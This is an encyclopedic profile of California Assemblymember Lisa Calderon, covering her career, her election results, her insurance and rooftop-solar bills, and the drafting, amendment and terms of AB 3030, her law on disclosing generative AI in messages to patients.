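# Lisa Calderon, California Assemblymember and author of AB 3030

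## Work before the Legislature and elections to the Assembly, 1990 to 2026

Lisa Calderon is a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature, and the author of AB 3030, a 2024 law on artificial intelligence in health care. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video. A clinic might use it to draft a reply to a patient's message about a test result. A program that only flags suspicious X-rays is not generative AI. AB 3030 requires health care providers to tell patients when generative AI produced a message about their health. Providers can omit the notice if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message, and the law does not cover messages about appointments or billing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 28, 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2025.

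Calderon was first elected to the Assembly in November 2020, late in her career, after working for a Speaker of the Assembly and then for the parent company of a large electric utility. She now represents part of southeastern Los Angeles County and chairs the Assembly's Insurance Committee.

### The Assembly and the path of a bill

The Assembly has 80 members, who serve two-year terms and each represent roughly half a million people. The Senate, the upper house, has 40 members with four-year terms. A bill must pass both houses.

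A bill starts with its author, the legislator who introduces it and steers it through the Legislature. Many California bills also have a sponsor, which in Sacramento means an outside organisation that proposed the bill or formally backs it; a bill without one is author-sponsored. The author first presents the bill to one or more policy committees, which deal with its subject, such as health, insurance or privacy. Witnesses speak for and against it, and the members vote, often after asking for amendments. If the bill would cost the state money, it goes next to the Appropriations Committee, which considers the cost. Many bills die there without public debate on their merits, because the committee sets the costlier ones aside and later releases some and holds the rest.

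A bill that passes its Assembly committees goes to a floor vote, where an ordinary bill needs 41 votes. The Senate then repeats the process with its own policy committees, Appropriations Committee and floor vote, where an ordinary bill needs 21 votes. If the Senate amends the bill, the Assembly votes on the changes. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or do nothing, in which case it becomes law. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, though California legislators almost never do. Most new laws take effect on the following January 1, as AB 3030 did.

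### Willie Brown's office, then Edison

Calderon waited tables to pay her tuition at California State University, Sacramento, according to her Assembly office's *Biography*. Ballotpedia's *Lisa Calderon (California)* lists her degree as a bachelor's in business management and marketing.

Calderon's first political job was as an aide to Willie Brown, the San Francisco Democrat who presided over the Assembly and appointed its committee members and chairs as Speaker from 1980 to 1995, longer than anyone else. According to her Assembly office, she helped constituents deal with state and local government and was one of California's first Latina legislative aides. In those years she also organised against Proposition 187, a 1994 ballot measure to deny public schooling and most public health care to immigrants without legal status. Voters passed it, but a federal court stopped most of it from taking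 effect.

She then moved to Edison International, the parent company of the electric utility Southern California Edison. Her official biography mentions only an "electric utility company". *Lisa Calderon*, a profile by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, names the company and gives her job as government affairs director. Ballotpedia lists her as a "government and policy advisor", which could be an earlier title or a looser description of the same work.

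A government affairs director manages a company's dealings with public officials. At a utility, the director typically reviews new bills for their effect on the business, settles the company's position with its lawyers and engineers, and argues for that position with legislators and their staff, either in person or through lobbyists. The director also maintains relations with city councils and county supervisors. Electric utilities need a lot of this work because state regulators set their rates, and the legislature decides how much of their power must come from renewable sources and who pays when their equipment starts a wildfire. Calderon's Assembly office says her years at the utility gave her a better understanding of renewable energy policy and ways to reduce wildfire risk. She has also cited the job in campaigns, promising voters in a statement on the election guide BallotReady that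 she would draw on "my business experience working for Edison" to bring green energy jobs to the area.

By 2020, Calderon had seen the legislative process from the Speaker's office and from a regulated company with interests before the Legislature, but neither job involved medicine or software.

Calderon is usually said to have worked for Brown from 1990 to 1996 and at Edison from 1996 to 2020, but the exact years are less certain than her job titles. The Office of Assemblymember Lisa Calderon places the work for Brown early in her career and the utility job before her election, and CalMatters lists the two in the same order. Neither they nor Ballotpedia give dates for the jobs. The usual dates do fit what else is known, since the campaign against Proposition 187 fell in the middle of the Brown years and Brown left the legislature to become mayor of San Francisco in January 1996.

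### The open seat of 2020

In November 2019 Lisa Calderon's stepson Ian Calderon, the Assembly's majority leader, announced that he would not run again. He ranked just below the Speaker and had held District 57, in southeastern Los Angeles County, since 2012. California limits legislators to twelve years in total, so he could have stayed until 2024. Possible successors had little warning, because candidates had to file in December for the primary on March 3, 2020.

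Nine people ran. California uses a top-two primary, which Ballotpedia's *Primaries in California, 2020* describes as a single ballot with every candidate on it. The two who receive the most votes go on to the general election, whatever their party. Ballotpedia gives these results for District 57:

| Candidate | Party | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica Martinez | Republican | 23,752 | 28.7% |
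| Lisa Calderon | Democratic | 16,622 | 20.1% |
| Sylvia Rubio | Democratic | 14,123 | 17.1% |
| Josue Alvarado | Democratic | 11,361 | 13.7% |
| Vanessa Tyson | Democratic | 7,121 | 8.6% |
| Primo Castro | Democratic | 3,156 | 3.8% |
| Gary Mendez | Democratic | 2,799 | 3.4% |
| Dora Sandoval | Democratic | 2,445 | 3.0% |
| Oscar Valladares | Democratic | 1,297 | 1.6% |

Calderon won about a fifth of the primary vote, yet she became the clear favourite for November. Martinez, the only Republican, finished first because Republican votes were not split. The eight Democrats took 71.3% between them and were in effect competing for the second place on the November ballot. Calderon won it, so she would face a Republican in a district where most primary voters had chosen a Democrat.

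In March, Calderon beat Rubio for the place against Martinez by 2,499 votes, about three percentage points. This was the closest she has come to losing an Assembly race. Her surname probably helped, since voters in the district had seen a Calderon on the ballot at every Assembly election since 2012, but it isn't known how many votes it gained her.

Given the same votes, separate party primaries would also have sent Calderon and Martinez to the general election, Calderon with 28% of the Democratic total. But the top-two system put the Republicans at risk of having no candidate in November. If a second Republican had split Martinez's vote evenly, two Democrats would have advanced, and Calderon would have had to beat Rubio again.

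In the general election Calderon won 114,122 votes to Martinez's 74,371, or 60.5% to 39.5%. Her share was well below the Democrats' combined share in March, probably in part because a contested Democratic presidential primary that month gave Democrats more reason to turn out. It was also about four points below Ian Calderon's share when he beat Martinez in 2018. Lisa Calderon took office on December 7, 2020.

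### District 57 becomes District 56

Calderon won Assembly District 57 in 2020 and has won District 56 in every election since. The number changed because of redistricting, not because she moved. California's Citizens Redistricting Commission redraws the map after each census and can renumber the districts. The 2021 map gave the number 56 to the area around Whittier, Calderon's home city. Candidates first ran on that map in 2022, and Ballotpedia's *California State Assembly District 56* dates the new boundaries from December 5 of that year.

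Calderon represented District 57 from 2020 to 2022, after Ian Calderon, and has represented District 56 since 2022, after Eduardo Garcia, according to the table of officeholders at the foot of her Ballotpedia entry. The Office of Assemblymember Lisa Calderon states that voters elected her in November 2020 to represent the 56th District. The district with that number elected Garcia that day and covered a different area; he is a Democrat from Coachella, in the desert more than a hundred miles to the east. The Ballotpedia entry opens by saying that Calderon assumed office on December 5, 2022, which is correct for District 56 but two years after she joined the Assembly.

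### Four general elections against the same opponent

Martinez, a Whittier city council member from 2020 to 2024, has been the Republican candidate every time Calderon has run. The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from Ballotpedia, and those for 2026 come from a count the state has not yet certified.

| General election | District | Calderon | Martinez | Calderon's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 57 | 114,122 (60.5%) | 74,371 (39.5%) | 21.0 points |
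| November 2022 | 56 | 62,079 (58.5%) | 44,105 (41.5%) | 17.0 points |
| November 2024 | 56 | 94,470 (56.7%) | 72,198 (43.3%) | 13.4 points |
| November 2026 | 56 | 101,495 (68.4%) | 46,836 (31.6%) | 36.8 points |

The first three rows show a decline, but the 2020 and 2022 results should be compared with care because the 2021 map changed the electorate and far fewer people vote in a year without a presidential race. The loss of about two points from 2022 to 2024 is real, since the district was the same in both years. In 2024 Calderon also ran a little behind Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential candidate, who carried the district by 17.8 points. Calderon's 13-point lead was still comfortable in a bad year for Democrats. The election came five weeks after Newsom signed AB 3030.

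In both the 2022 and 2024 primaries, Calderon was the only Democrat, running against two Republicans, Martinez and Natasha Serrano, so the only open question was which Republican would face her in November. She took 59.7% of the primary vote in 2022 and 56.4% in 2024, each within about a point of her November result.

The 2026 primary, on June 2, had two candidates, so both were certain to advance. The California Secretary of State's *State Assembly District 56* (2026), an unofficial count from a week after the vote, gave Calderon 59,788 votes (64.1%) and Martinez 33,525 (35.9%). Later ballots added a few hundred votes but did not change the percentages.

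On November 3, 2026, Calderon won a fourth term by her widest margin yet. The vote totals could still change slightly, but not enough to alter the result. The Secretary of State has until December 11 to certify them, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026).

Calderon's share of the vote rose from 56.7% to 68.4% in an election in which Democrats gained eight Assembly seats, so it would be a mistake to read the increase as a verdict on her. Democrats now hold 68 of the 80 seats, their largest Assembly majority ever. Other Democratic incumbents in southeastern Los Angeles County made similar gains. Blanca Pacheco, in District 64, rose from 62.5% in 2024 to 72.3%, and José Solache, in District 62, from 66.0% to 78.1%. Calderon's gain of 11.7 points was between theirs. Compared with 2022, the last election without a presidential race, Calderon's total rose by more than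 39,000 votes and Martinez's by fewer than 3,000.

The term Calderon won in 2024 ends on December 7, 2026, when the next one begins. Under the twelve-year limit, she could run twice more, in 2028 and 2030, and stay in the Assembly until the end of 2032.

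## Committees and legislation in the Assembly since 2020

### Committee posts

In the 2025–26 session, Calderon chaired the Insurance Committee and sat on the Appropriations, Emergency Management, Human Services, and Utilities and Energy committees, according to her Assembly office in August 2026. That same month, GovBuddy, a commercial directory of legislators, also listed her on Public Employment and Retirement. The official list is more reliable, since the directory's entry names Appropriations three times and looks like it was compiled automatically and not checked. Any of these posts could change when the next two-year session opens on December 7, 2026.

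Calderon has chaired the Insurance Committee since the 2023–24 session, after the previous chair, Tom Daly, left the Assembly. Speaker Robert Rivas reappointed her in December 2024. In her statement, *Assemblymember Lisa Calderon Responds to Insurance Committee Chair Assignment* (2024), she spoke of continuing in the post.

The Assembly Committee on Insurance has 17 members. It hears bills on home, car and liability insurance, workers' compensation, and state unemployment, disability and family leave benefits. Health insurance bills go to the Health Committee. The Insurance Committee's *Legislative Bill Summary* (2025) lists 53 bills for that year, 19 of them on property insurance. The chair schedules hearings and oversees the staff who write the analysis that members read before they vote. The Insurance Commissioner, whom voters elect separately, reviews insurers' rates. The committee does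 not set premiums, but it can question the commissioner in public.

### Student aid, smoke, water and trees

Four laws from Calderon's first two years account for much of what her official biography says about legislation.

AB 288, signed in 2022, restricts scholarship displacement, in which a college cuts a student's grant by the amount of a private scholarship the student wins, leaving the student no better off. The law bans this for students who qualify for federal Pell Grants or for state aid under the California Dream Act. A college can still reduce its grant if the student's total gift aid would exceed the cost of attendance.

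AB 619 of 2021, which followed several years of severe wildfire smoke, required the state's public health department to write guidelines that counties could use when smoke or other pollution makes the air dangerous. AB 2251 of 2022 required the state forestry department to plan for a 10% increase in urban tree cover by 2035. Both are planning laws, so their effect depends on how counties and cities use the plans and who pays.

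AB 1845, also from 2022, lets the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, the region's water wholesaler, hire a single contractor to design and build certain drought projects. Public agencies in California normally have to finish the design before taking bids for construction, which is slower.

### AB 2428 and pay for adult day centres

Calderon's main health bill outside AI was AB 2428 of 2024, about Community-Based Adult Services. These are day centres for older people and adults with disabilities, many of whom would otherwise need a nursing home. The centres provide nursing, therapy and meals. Medi-Cal, California's public health coverage for people with low incomes, pays for them.

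Under Medi-Cal's fee-for-service system, the state pays providers directly for each service. Under managed care, it pays a health plan a fixed amount per member, and the plan pays the providers. Day centres mostly deal with managed care plans. The law already required those plans to pay a centre what it would have received under fee-for-service, unless the plan and the centre agreed on "a different amount".

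Plans and centres could agree on a payment below the fee-for-service rate. A small centre that depends on one or two plans for nearly all its clients may find it hard to refuse a low offer. AB 2428 would have still let them negotiate but made the fee-for-service rate the minimum.

CalMatters' *AB 2428* (2024) shows that earlier versions of the bill would have required back payments. Plans that had paid too little since July 1, 2019 would have had to make up the difference by January 2025. They would have borne the cost, because the state would not have had to recalculate its past payments to them. The final version dropped the back payments and applied the minimum only to future agreements.

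The Assembly gave the bill final approval by 63 votes to 0 on August 22, according to FastDemocracy's *AB 2428* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on September 14, two weeks before he signed AB 3030. The Legislature did not override the veto, so the old rule remained and plans could still agree on lower rates with centres.

### Food aid

Calderon's largest proposal of 2026 also failed, this time before reaching the governor. It concerned CalFresh, California's name for the federal food assistance programme. Under federal law, adults without dependents who are classed as able to work can receive only three months of benefits in three years unless they meet a work requirement or qualify for an exemption. In July 2025 President Trump signed House Resolution 1, which made severe cuts to the programme, according to the Office of Assemblymember Lisa Calderon's *AB 2299* (2026). According to the findings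 in Calderon's bill, nearly a million Californians were likely to lose benefits.

AB 2299 would have used state money to replace benefits for people who had reached the time limit and for people, such as refugees, who had lost eligibility because of their humanitarian immigration status. According to CalMatters' *AB 2299* (2026), the first version would have set up a new programme. In April Calderon changed the bill to expand the California Food Assistance Program instead, which already served some immigrants whom the federal rules excluded.

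The California Association of Food Banks was one of the bill's seven sponsors, according to its *Hunger Legislation Tracker* (2026). The bill passed the Assembly in May with 64 votes, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it on August 13, and the full Senate never voted on it. AB 798 of 2025, a much smaller measure that is now law, added diapers and wipes to the supplies that the state's emergency food bank reserve can provide in a disaster.

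### Insurance after the Los Angeles fires

In January 2025, fires in and around Pacific Palisades and Altadena destroyed more than 16,000 buildings. Many of the owners were insured only by the FAIR Plan, California's insurer of last resort, which sells basic property insurance to people who cannot get it elsewhere. Every company that sells property insurance in California must belong to the plan, which is not a state agency, and members share its profits and losses in proportion to the premiums they collect. In February the plan ran short of money for claims and had to collect $1 billion from its members, which could pass part of the cost on to their customers.

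Calderon was by then in her third year as committee chair. Most of her bills on property insurance since the fires have concerned the FAIR Plan.

| Bill | Main effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 226 | Lets the FAIR Plan ask a state bank to issue bonds to pay claims | Law, October 2025 |
| AB 234 | Gives two legislative leaders nonvoting seats on the plan's governing committee | Law, October 2025 |
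| AB 888 | Sets up grants to make homes more resistant to wildfire | Law, October 2025 |
| AB 75 | Would have made insurers tell homeowners before photographing their property from the air, and let owners dispute the images | Held in Senate Appropriations, 2025 |
| AB 232 | Would have created savings accounts for disaster costs, with changes to income tax | Failed |
| AB 570 | Would have halved, to 15 days, the time insurers have to send a free copy of a policy after a loss | Still in the Senate in late August 2026 |
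| AB 69 | Aims to move FAIR Plan customers back to ordinary insurers | Law, September 2026 |
| AB 1680 | Adds fines for the FAIR Plan and lets the commissioner order broader cover | Law, September 2026 |

AB 226 is probably the most important of these. If another fire exhausts the plan's funds, the plan can borrow and repay over years instead of demanding the whole sum from insurers at once. This spreads the cost of a disaster but does not reduce it. Newsom signed AB 226 and AB 234 in a package of five insurance bills by members of both parties. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bipartisan package of bills reforming California's insurer* (2025) presented the package as a response to fires like those in January.

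AB 69, which took two years to pass, changes the FAIR Plan's existing clearinghouse, through which ordinary insurers can offer policies to the plan's customers. From 2028 the plan may give those insurers the customers' details, and an insurer must send any offer to the customer and the broker at the same time. Brokers must take a course on their duty to tell customers about other options. From May 2027 insurers must also report every quarter how many customers they have taken on, which should show whether the clearinghouse works.

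AB 1680 began with a state Department of Insurance examination of the FAIR Plan. Insurance Journal's *Bill Introduced to 'Transform' the California FAIR Plan* (2026) reported that the plan had failed to comply with 17 recommendations. Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara then sponsored the bill, and Calderon introduced it in February 2026. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1680* (2026), the plan must correct violations found by examiners or pay up to $20,000 for each failure. Seventeen such failures would cost at most $340,000, a trivial sum for an insurer that needed $1 billion in 2025. The bill's other powers may matter more, since the commissioner can now require the plan to change its policy limits and offer renters more cover. Rosales (2026), in *The Make It Fair Act Proposes to Expand Insurance Coverages*, questioned what that wider cover would cost and how much it would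 achieve.

Calderon also chaired oversight hearings on March 19, May 28 and July 2, 2025, and on February 18, 2026. The FAIR Plan's president, Victoria Roach, appeared at the May hearing. Lara appeared at the other three to discuss the Sustainable Insurance Strategy, which lets insurers set rates using computer models of future wildfire losses if they also sell more policies in high-risk areas. Each agenda named one invited witness, followed by public comment, and none listed fire survivors or consumer groups.

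### The rooftop solar bill and the Edison job

The sharpest criticism of Calderon's record concerns AB 942, a 2025 bill on rooftop solar power. Households that installed panels before April 15, 2023 receive credit at the full retail price for surplus electricity they send to the grid. The state had told them this would last 20 years. AB 942 would have cut the period to 10 years and ended the credit when a home was sold, moving the customer or the buyer to a newer, much lower rate.

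Calderon argued that the credits raised bills for people without solar panels. Solar households buy less electricity, so they contribute less to the cost of poles and wires, and other customers cover the difference. The state's Public Utilities Commission had suggested a similar cut that February. The Public Advocates Office, the commission's independent consumer advocate, supported the bill in *AB 942 (Calderon)* (2025). Some labour groups also supported it.

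Opponents objected that solar owners had spent tens of thousands of dollars and signed agreements that promised 20 years of credits. That objection would stand even if Calderon was right about the costs. Environmental groups also disputed how much the credits contributed to high bills, citing an analysis by the economist Richard McCann for the solar industry. McCann found that the three big utilities' spending on the grid had risen by 300% over 20 years in which demand stayed flat.

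Critics also pointed to her earlier career. *Former Edison executive, now a California lawmaker, seeks to cut rooftop solar*, a Los Angeles Times report by Petersen, said that Calderon had worked for 25 years at Southern California Edison and its parent company, where her last job was managing its political action committee, which gives money to candidates. Edison and the parent company of San Diego Gas & Electric each gave her campaign $11,000 in 2024, and Pacific Gas & Electric gave $8,000. One solar owner told Petersen that the bill looked like an attempt by the utilities to slow the spread of solar. In KQED's *California bill to cut solar incentives prompts fierce debate*, the head of the state's solar trade association also raised her job at Edison.

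Calderon replied that she was not acting for the utilities, that her only aim was to lower energy costs, and that donations had "no bearing on any policy decisions I make". Edison objected to the word "executive", but KTLA reported that the company's own political committee had called her one in more than a dozen federal filings. Edison and Calderon's office said the term was a broad category for election reports, not her rank in the company. Her title matters less than her work for the company, which nobody disputes. The consumer advocate also supported the bill, so the case for it did not come only from utilities, but this does not establish why Calderon took it up.

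Calderon dropped the 10-year limit from AB 942 before its first committee vote, on April 30, which it passed by 10 to 5. The Assembly approved the amended bill by 46 to 14, a modest total for a Democratic bill there. Fourteen environmental groups called the bill "the antithesis of good leadership" in a letter publicised by EWG's *National, state environmental groups urge California Senate to halt anti-solar AB 942* (2025). A Senate committee then removed the rule about home sales in July, and Calderon agreed. The Climate Center moved from opposition to neutrality, according to its *AB 942 (Calderon) Removing Protections from Solar Customers* (2025). The remaining bill would have taken a climate rebate away from households with electricity bills under $300 a year, except those in low-income discount programmes. CalMatters' *AB 942* (2025) lists no action after August 29, 2025, when the bill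 went to the Senate Rules Committee. It died there when the session ended.

California Environmental Voters, an advocacy group that rates legislators on bills it selects, gave Calderon 77% for 2025. She lost marks for supporting three bills the group opposed, on oil, environmental review and port pollution. She also lost marks for abstaining twice on the Assembly floor on AB 1167, a bill about utilities' political spending that she had supported in committee. The group also notes that she has accepted oil money. Its 2025 scorecard does not include a vote on AB 942.

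Her lifetime score of 83% is too high because it averages eight yearly scores starting in 2018, almost three years before she took office. The first three must belong to another legislator. Her own scores, from 2021 to 2025, average 76%, with a low of 62% in 2022.

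## How generative AI in health care reached Calderon's agenda, 2024

On April 9, 2024, Calderon presented two bills in a row to the Assembly Health Committee. AB 2428 concerned pay for adult day centres, and she brought two witnesses from the centres' trade association. She had no witnesses for AB 3030, only staff to answer technical questions, and the discussion took about three minutes.

According to a CalMatters transcript, Calderon explained the bill by saying that pilot programmes across the state were testing generative AI as a way to help clinicians write to patients. She named one at UC San Diego Health, which had added the technology to MyChart, an online portal where patients and doctors exchange messages. She argued that as more providers did this, patients should know who they were communicating with, so that they could have confidence in their care. She called AB 3030 a "good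 governance" bill.

At the hearing, Calderon did not tell the committee who first suggested the idea for AB 3030. The bill was author-sponsored, and the two committee analyses written in April 2024 name no one either. In 2023 Senator Bill Dodd had proposed requiring state agencies to tell the public when they used generative AI to communicate and to explain how to reach a person. AB 3030 put the same two duties on health care providers. Dodd's bill died in the Senate Appropriations Committee, and he tried again in 2024, when legislators also proposed AI disclosure rules for lawyers, insurers and chatbots. Calderon may have taken the idea from one of these bills.

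### The pilot in San Diego

UC San Diego Health started its pilot in April 2023 with Epic Systems, which makes MyChart and the patient record software behind it. UC San Diego Today's *Introducing Dr. Chatbot*, the university's own account, explains that OpenAI's GPT-4 model drafted a reply from the patient's message and medical history. A doctor then edited and approved the draft before it went out. Christopher Longhurst, the health system's chief medical officer, called this human check critical because the model could make mistakes. After an ethics review by the health system's AI committee, the replies told patients that software had generated the message and a doctor had reviewed it.

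The first detailed results came out six days after Calderon's testimony. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) studied 122 doctors at UC San Diego. The software drafted replies to refill requests, questions about results, paperwork and general questions. A draft usually appeared within a minute, and the doctor clicked either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply".

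Fifty-two of the doctors had volunteered to use the drafts. The researchers gave 25 of them access at once and the other 27 access three weeks later, and compared both groups with 70 colleagues who did not have access. The researchers designed the study to detect a 20% cut in the time doctors spent on messages. Reading time rose by 21.8%, probably because doctors had a draft to read as well as the patient's message. Writing time did not change significantly, and replies were 17.9% longer.

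In one example of what the doctors' review could catch, a patient had written about a sore elbow and a knee that had stopped hurting. The software drafted a reply suggesting that the elbow might need an X-ray or physical therapy, although it was not supposed to give clinical advice. The doctor kept the friendly opening line about the knee and rewrote the rest, telling the patient that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and that an examination should come first.

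The one programme Calderon named already told patients about the AI and had doctors check every draft, so it was a better example of the openness she wanted than of the problem she described.

### The case for telling patients

In her written statement to both Assembly committees, Calderon said the bill was meant to maintain trust between patients and providers and to ensure that patients received accurate information. Her fact sheet, quoted in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024), is mostly about trust. She wrote that patients can take months to trust a provider, and that with generative AI they "struggle to understand who they are communicating with" and how providers use their information. She worried that this could discourage people from getting care. She also wrote that the technology could help doctors personalise treatment, so she was not arguing against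 its use.

The point about accuracy is weaker. A disclaimer does not correct a wrong message, though it may prompt the patient to question one. The Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which heard the bill on April 23, relied on exactly this effect. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024), an analysis by the committee consultant Slater Sharp, argues that patients who know about the AI can treat its instructions with suitable scepticism. Sharp gave three reasons for caution that do not appear in Calderon's statement or fact sheet:

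- **Bias.** AI can reproduce unfairness in the data it learns from. In 2007 researchers developed an algorithm to estimate whether a woman who had had a caesarean could safely give birth vaginally. A study ten years later found that it predicted less success for Black and Latino patients, and doctors performed more caesareans on them as a result.
- **Memory.** Developers cannot reliably remove a piece of information from a trained model without training it again from scratch. That is a privacy risk if the information comes from medical records.
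- **Hallucination.** Generative AI can produce convincing statements that are false. Sharp imagined an AI assistant telling an elderly patient to swallow thirty Tylenol tablets, and acknowledged that nothing like this had yet happened.

A disclaimer helps mainly with hallucination. A patient who knows software wrote an instruction can call the clinic before following it, but cannot see bias in the training data or remove a medical record from a model. The caesarean algorithm was not generative AI, so AB 3030 would not have applied to it.

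Lisa Murawski, the consultant who analysed the bill for the California Assembly Health Committee, was less sure that the notices would be useful. In the committee's *Agenda* (2024), she warned of notification fatigue, where people see so many notices that they stop paying attention. She also asked why a clinic should have to disclose a reply drafted by generative AI but not one drafted by older software that followed fixed rules. Still, she thought the state should not wait for a perfect solution before regulating.

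### From no penalties to criminal ones

Calderon introduced AB 3030 on February 16, the last day for new bills that year. The Assembly did not send it to a committee until March 21, the same day she amended it. This timing suggests that the February text was a placeholder, which legislators often file to meet the deadline and fill in later. After that, the bill changed six times:

| Text | If a clinician had reviewed the message | If a provider broke the rule | Other changes |
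|---|---|---|---|
| March 21 | Disclaimer required; provider could mention the review | No licence discipline, no civil or criminal liability | Covered online and telephone replies |
| April 11 | Same | Protection from civil lawsuits removed, the rest largely kept | None of note |
| April 25 | Disclaimer required, and written ones had to mention the review | All special protection removed | Covered all written and spoken messages; set out where the disclaimer must appear |
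| June 18 | Same | Violation a crime | Covered only messages with patient clinical information |
| June 27 | No disclaimer required | Enforcement by licensing authorities, no new crime | None of note |
| August 15 | Same | Same | No major change |

Under the March text, a hospital that ignored the law would have faced no consequences. Calderon told the Health Committee's staff that she had left out the "teeth" on purpose. She wanted to signal to the market what the state expected without regulating too much.

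Murawski objected to the bill's protection from civil and criminal liability. She wrote that it was unnecessary because the bill created no such penalties, and that it could cause confusion about liability for things other than a missing disclaimer. For example, a hospital might have tried to use it as a defense against a claim by a patient harmed by a false message. She also thought a blanket exemption would set a bad precedent for later AI laws.

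Calderon accepted the committee's amendments at the April 9 hearing. Vanessa Gonzalez of the California Hospital Association then said the association had no position on the bill but did not want to lose the protection from liability. No one else raised a concern.

The amended text, in LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), still protected providers from losing a licence over a missing disclaimer. It also exempted them from section 1290 of the state health code, which makes certain violations misdemeanours or lesser offences. The Privacy Committee had both protections removed two weeks later. Sharp saw no clear reason to give AI messages special treatment when they needed more care than messages written by people. He argued that the exemptions would encourage providers to put adopting the technology ahead of patient safety. Calderon agreed to a complete rewrite.

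The rewrite removed a few exemptions and would make AB 3030 one of California's licensing rules for hospitals and clinics. Breaking those rules is generally a crime, and the June 18 text, which the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) reprints with the later changes, treated a violation as a new crime. Less than three months earlier, the bill had carried no penalties and the Hospital Association had taken no position on it. The association now opposed it.

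### The human review exemption

The other major dispute was over messages that a clinician had already checked. Every version of the bill from March 21 to June 18 required a disclaimer on them. The California Radiological Society had questioned this requirement before the first hearing, noting that AI drafts some scan reports, which a radiologist then reviews and completes. It also gave the example of an email that AI starts and a doctor edits and finishes, which is almost exactly how the San Diego pilot worked.

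In April, the Privacy Committee changed the bill to require providers to disclose both the AI and the review. The Senate Health Committee reversed this in June. Calderon told its members on June 26 that their staff had worked with her office on amendments "to strike a balance and address opposition's concerns", and that she accepted all of them. According to CalMatters, she called the work "a heavy lift". The new text followed on June 27 and exempted messages that a provider had "read and reviewed". No one at the hearing said who had proposed the exemption.

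Mark Farouk of the Hospital Association told the senators that the amendments had resolved its issues and it would drop its opposition. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, also went neutral. The hospitals had not won back the protection they wanted in April, since regulators could still act against a provider's licence. But the amendments also added the exemption and removed the criminal penalty, and it is hard to tell which change mattered more to the hospitals.

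In their joint August letter, *AB 3030 (Calderon)*, Farouk and Soares (2024) confirmed that both associations were neutral on the bill. They wrote that patients want to know whether messages "really came from those providers or were generated by AI". A message drafted by AI and reviewed by a provider is both, and the amended bill treated it as coming from the provider.

The exemption meant that the bill no longer covered UC San Diego's pilot. The pilot's notice read "generated automatically" and came at the end of the replies that Tai-Seale and colleagues published. The April 25 text would have required UC San Diego to mention generative AI in the notice and move it to the top. Under the June 27 text, the hospital could drop the notice as long as doctors kept reviewing the drafts. On June 26, Calderon explained that disclosure would apply only to messages no licensed professional had reviewed.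 Moments later she cited the pilot again, without mentioning that its messages would now be exempt.

A reasonable argument for the exemption is that a doctor who reads and corrects a draft takes responsibility for it, as with a letter drafted by an assistant. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to keep a person involved, because unreviewed messages need a disclaimer. However, the bill set no standard for how carefully the provider must read. Once the first group of doctors in the pilot had drafts, they typically started a reply 31 seconds after opening a message and took about another minute to write it. That may be enough time for a refill request, but a patient who isn't told about the use of AI has no reason to wonder how closely the doctor checked a draft.

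UC San Diego kept its notice anyway. Some members of its AI committee had doubted it was necessary, since doctors already use other shortcuts and mentioning AI might worry patients. Longhurst and two colleagues explained the decision in a May 2025 article, summarised in *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?* from Becker's Hospital Review. They argued that patients may notice when a reply does not sound like their doctor, and that not disclosing the AI could then damage trust. This is close to Calderon's original argument, and it applies equally to reviewed messages.

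### Support, votes and signature

In April AB 3030 had no registered supporters or opponents. The Medical Board of California, which licenses and disciplines most of the state's doctors, was the first important body to back it. In May the board's staff recommended support because the bill matched new national guidance that doctors should be open about their use of AI. Aaron Bone, the board's chief of legislation, testified for the bill at the June hearing as Calderon's only witness. By August the board also listed the advocacy group Oakland Privacy as a supporter and found no remaining opponents.

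After the June amendments, ATA Action (2024), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, wrote to Calderon in July that it was now "happy to support" the bill. It warned that the definition of "patient clinical information" was broad and that regulators would have to clarify it.

No legislator voted against AB 3030 at any stage, according to FastDemocracy's *Health care services*:

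| Date in 2024 | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 9 | Assembly Health Committee | 16–0 |
| April 23 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 10–0 |
| May 8 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 15–0 |
| May 20 | Full Assembly | 71–0 |
| June 26 | Senate Health Committee | 11–0 |
| August 15 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 7–0 |
| August 30 | Full Senate | 40–0 |
| August 31 | Full Assembly, on the Senate's changes | 75–0 |

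The bill changed considerably between its unanimous votes. In May, the Assembly passed a version that required disclaimers on reviewed messages. On August 31, after about a minute of discussion, it approved a version without that requirement. Calderon is not among the 75 members recorded as voting yes that day, so she was presumably one of the four who did not vote.

The bill's passage through the Senate was probably least certain on August 5, when the Appropriations Committee set it aside. The Medical Board expected only minor enforcement costs, and the committee released the bill ten days later. It reached Newsom on September 13, and he signed it on September 28.

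## AB 3030 in force and Calderon's record on AI since 2025

AB 3030 is now section 1339.75 of California's Health and Safety Code. A 2026 law on AI in medicine uses AB 3030's definitions and may forbid some of the messages that AB 3030 allows. Other legislators wrote that law and the rest of the health AI bills described below.

### What providers must do

As enacted, the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers hospitals, nursing homes and other health facilities, as well as clinics, doctors who practise alone, and group practices of two or more doctors. It does not cover health insurers or technology companies that offer medical chatbots directly to the public. It probably does not cover a dentist or psychologist in private practice either, unless the office counts as a clinic under state law.

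The law applies when one of these providers uses generative AI to produce a written or spoken message containing patient clinical information, meaning information about the patient's health. The message must include a disclaimer and clear instructions for reaching a person. Where the disclaimer goes depends on the medium:

| Type of message | Position of the disclaimer |
|---|---|
| Letter, email or other single message | Prominently at the beginning |
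| Chat or other continuous online exchange | Prominently on display throughout |
| Audio, such as an automated phone call | Spoken at the start and again at the end |
| Video | Prominently on display throughout |

Providers can choose their own wording for the disclaimer. The contact instructions can direct patients to a health care provider, an employee or another "appropriate person", so a clinic could comply by giving its front desk number. The law sets no deadline for a response.

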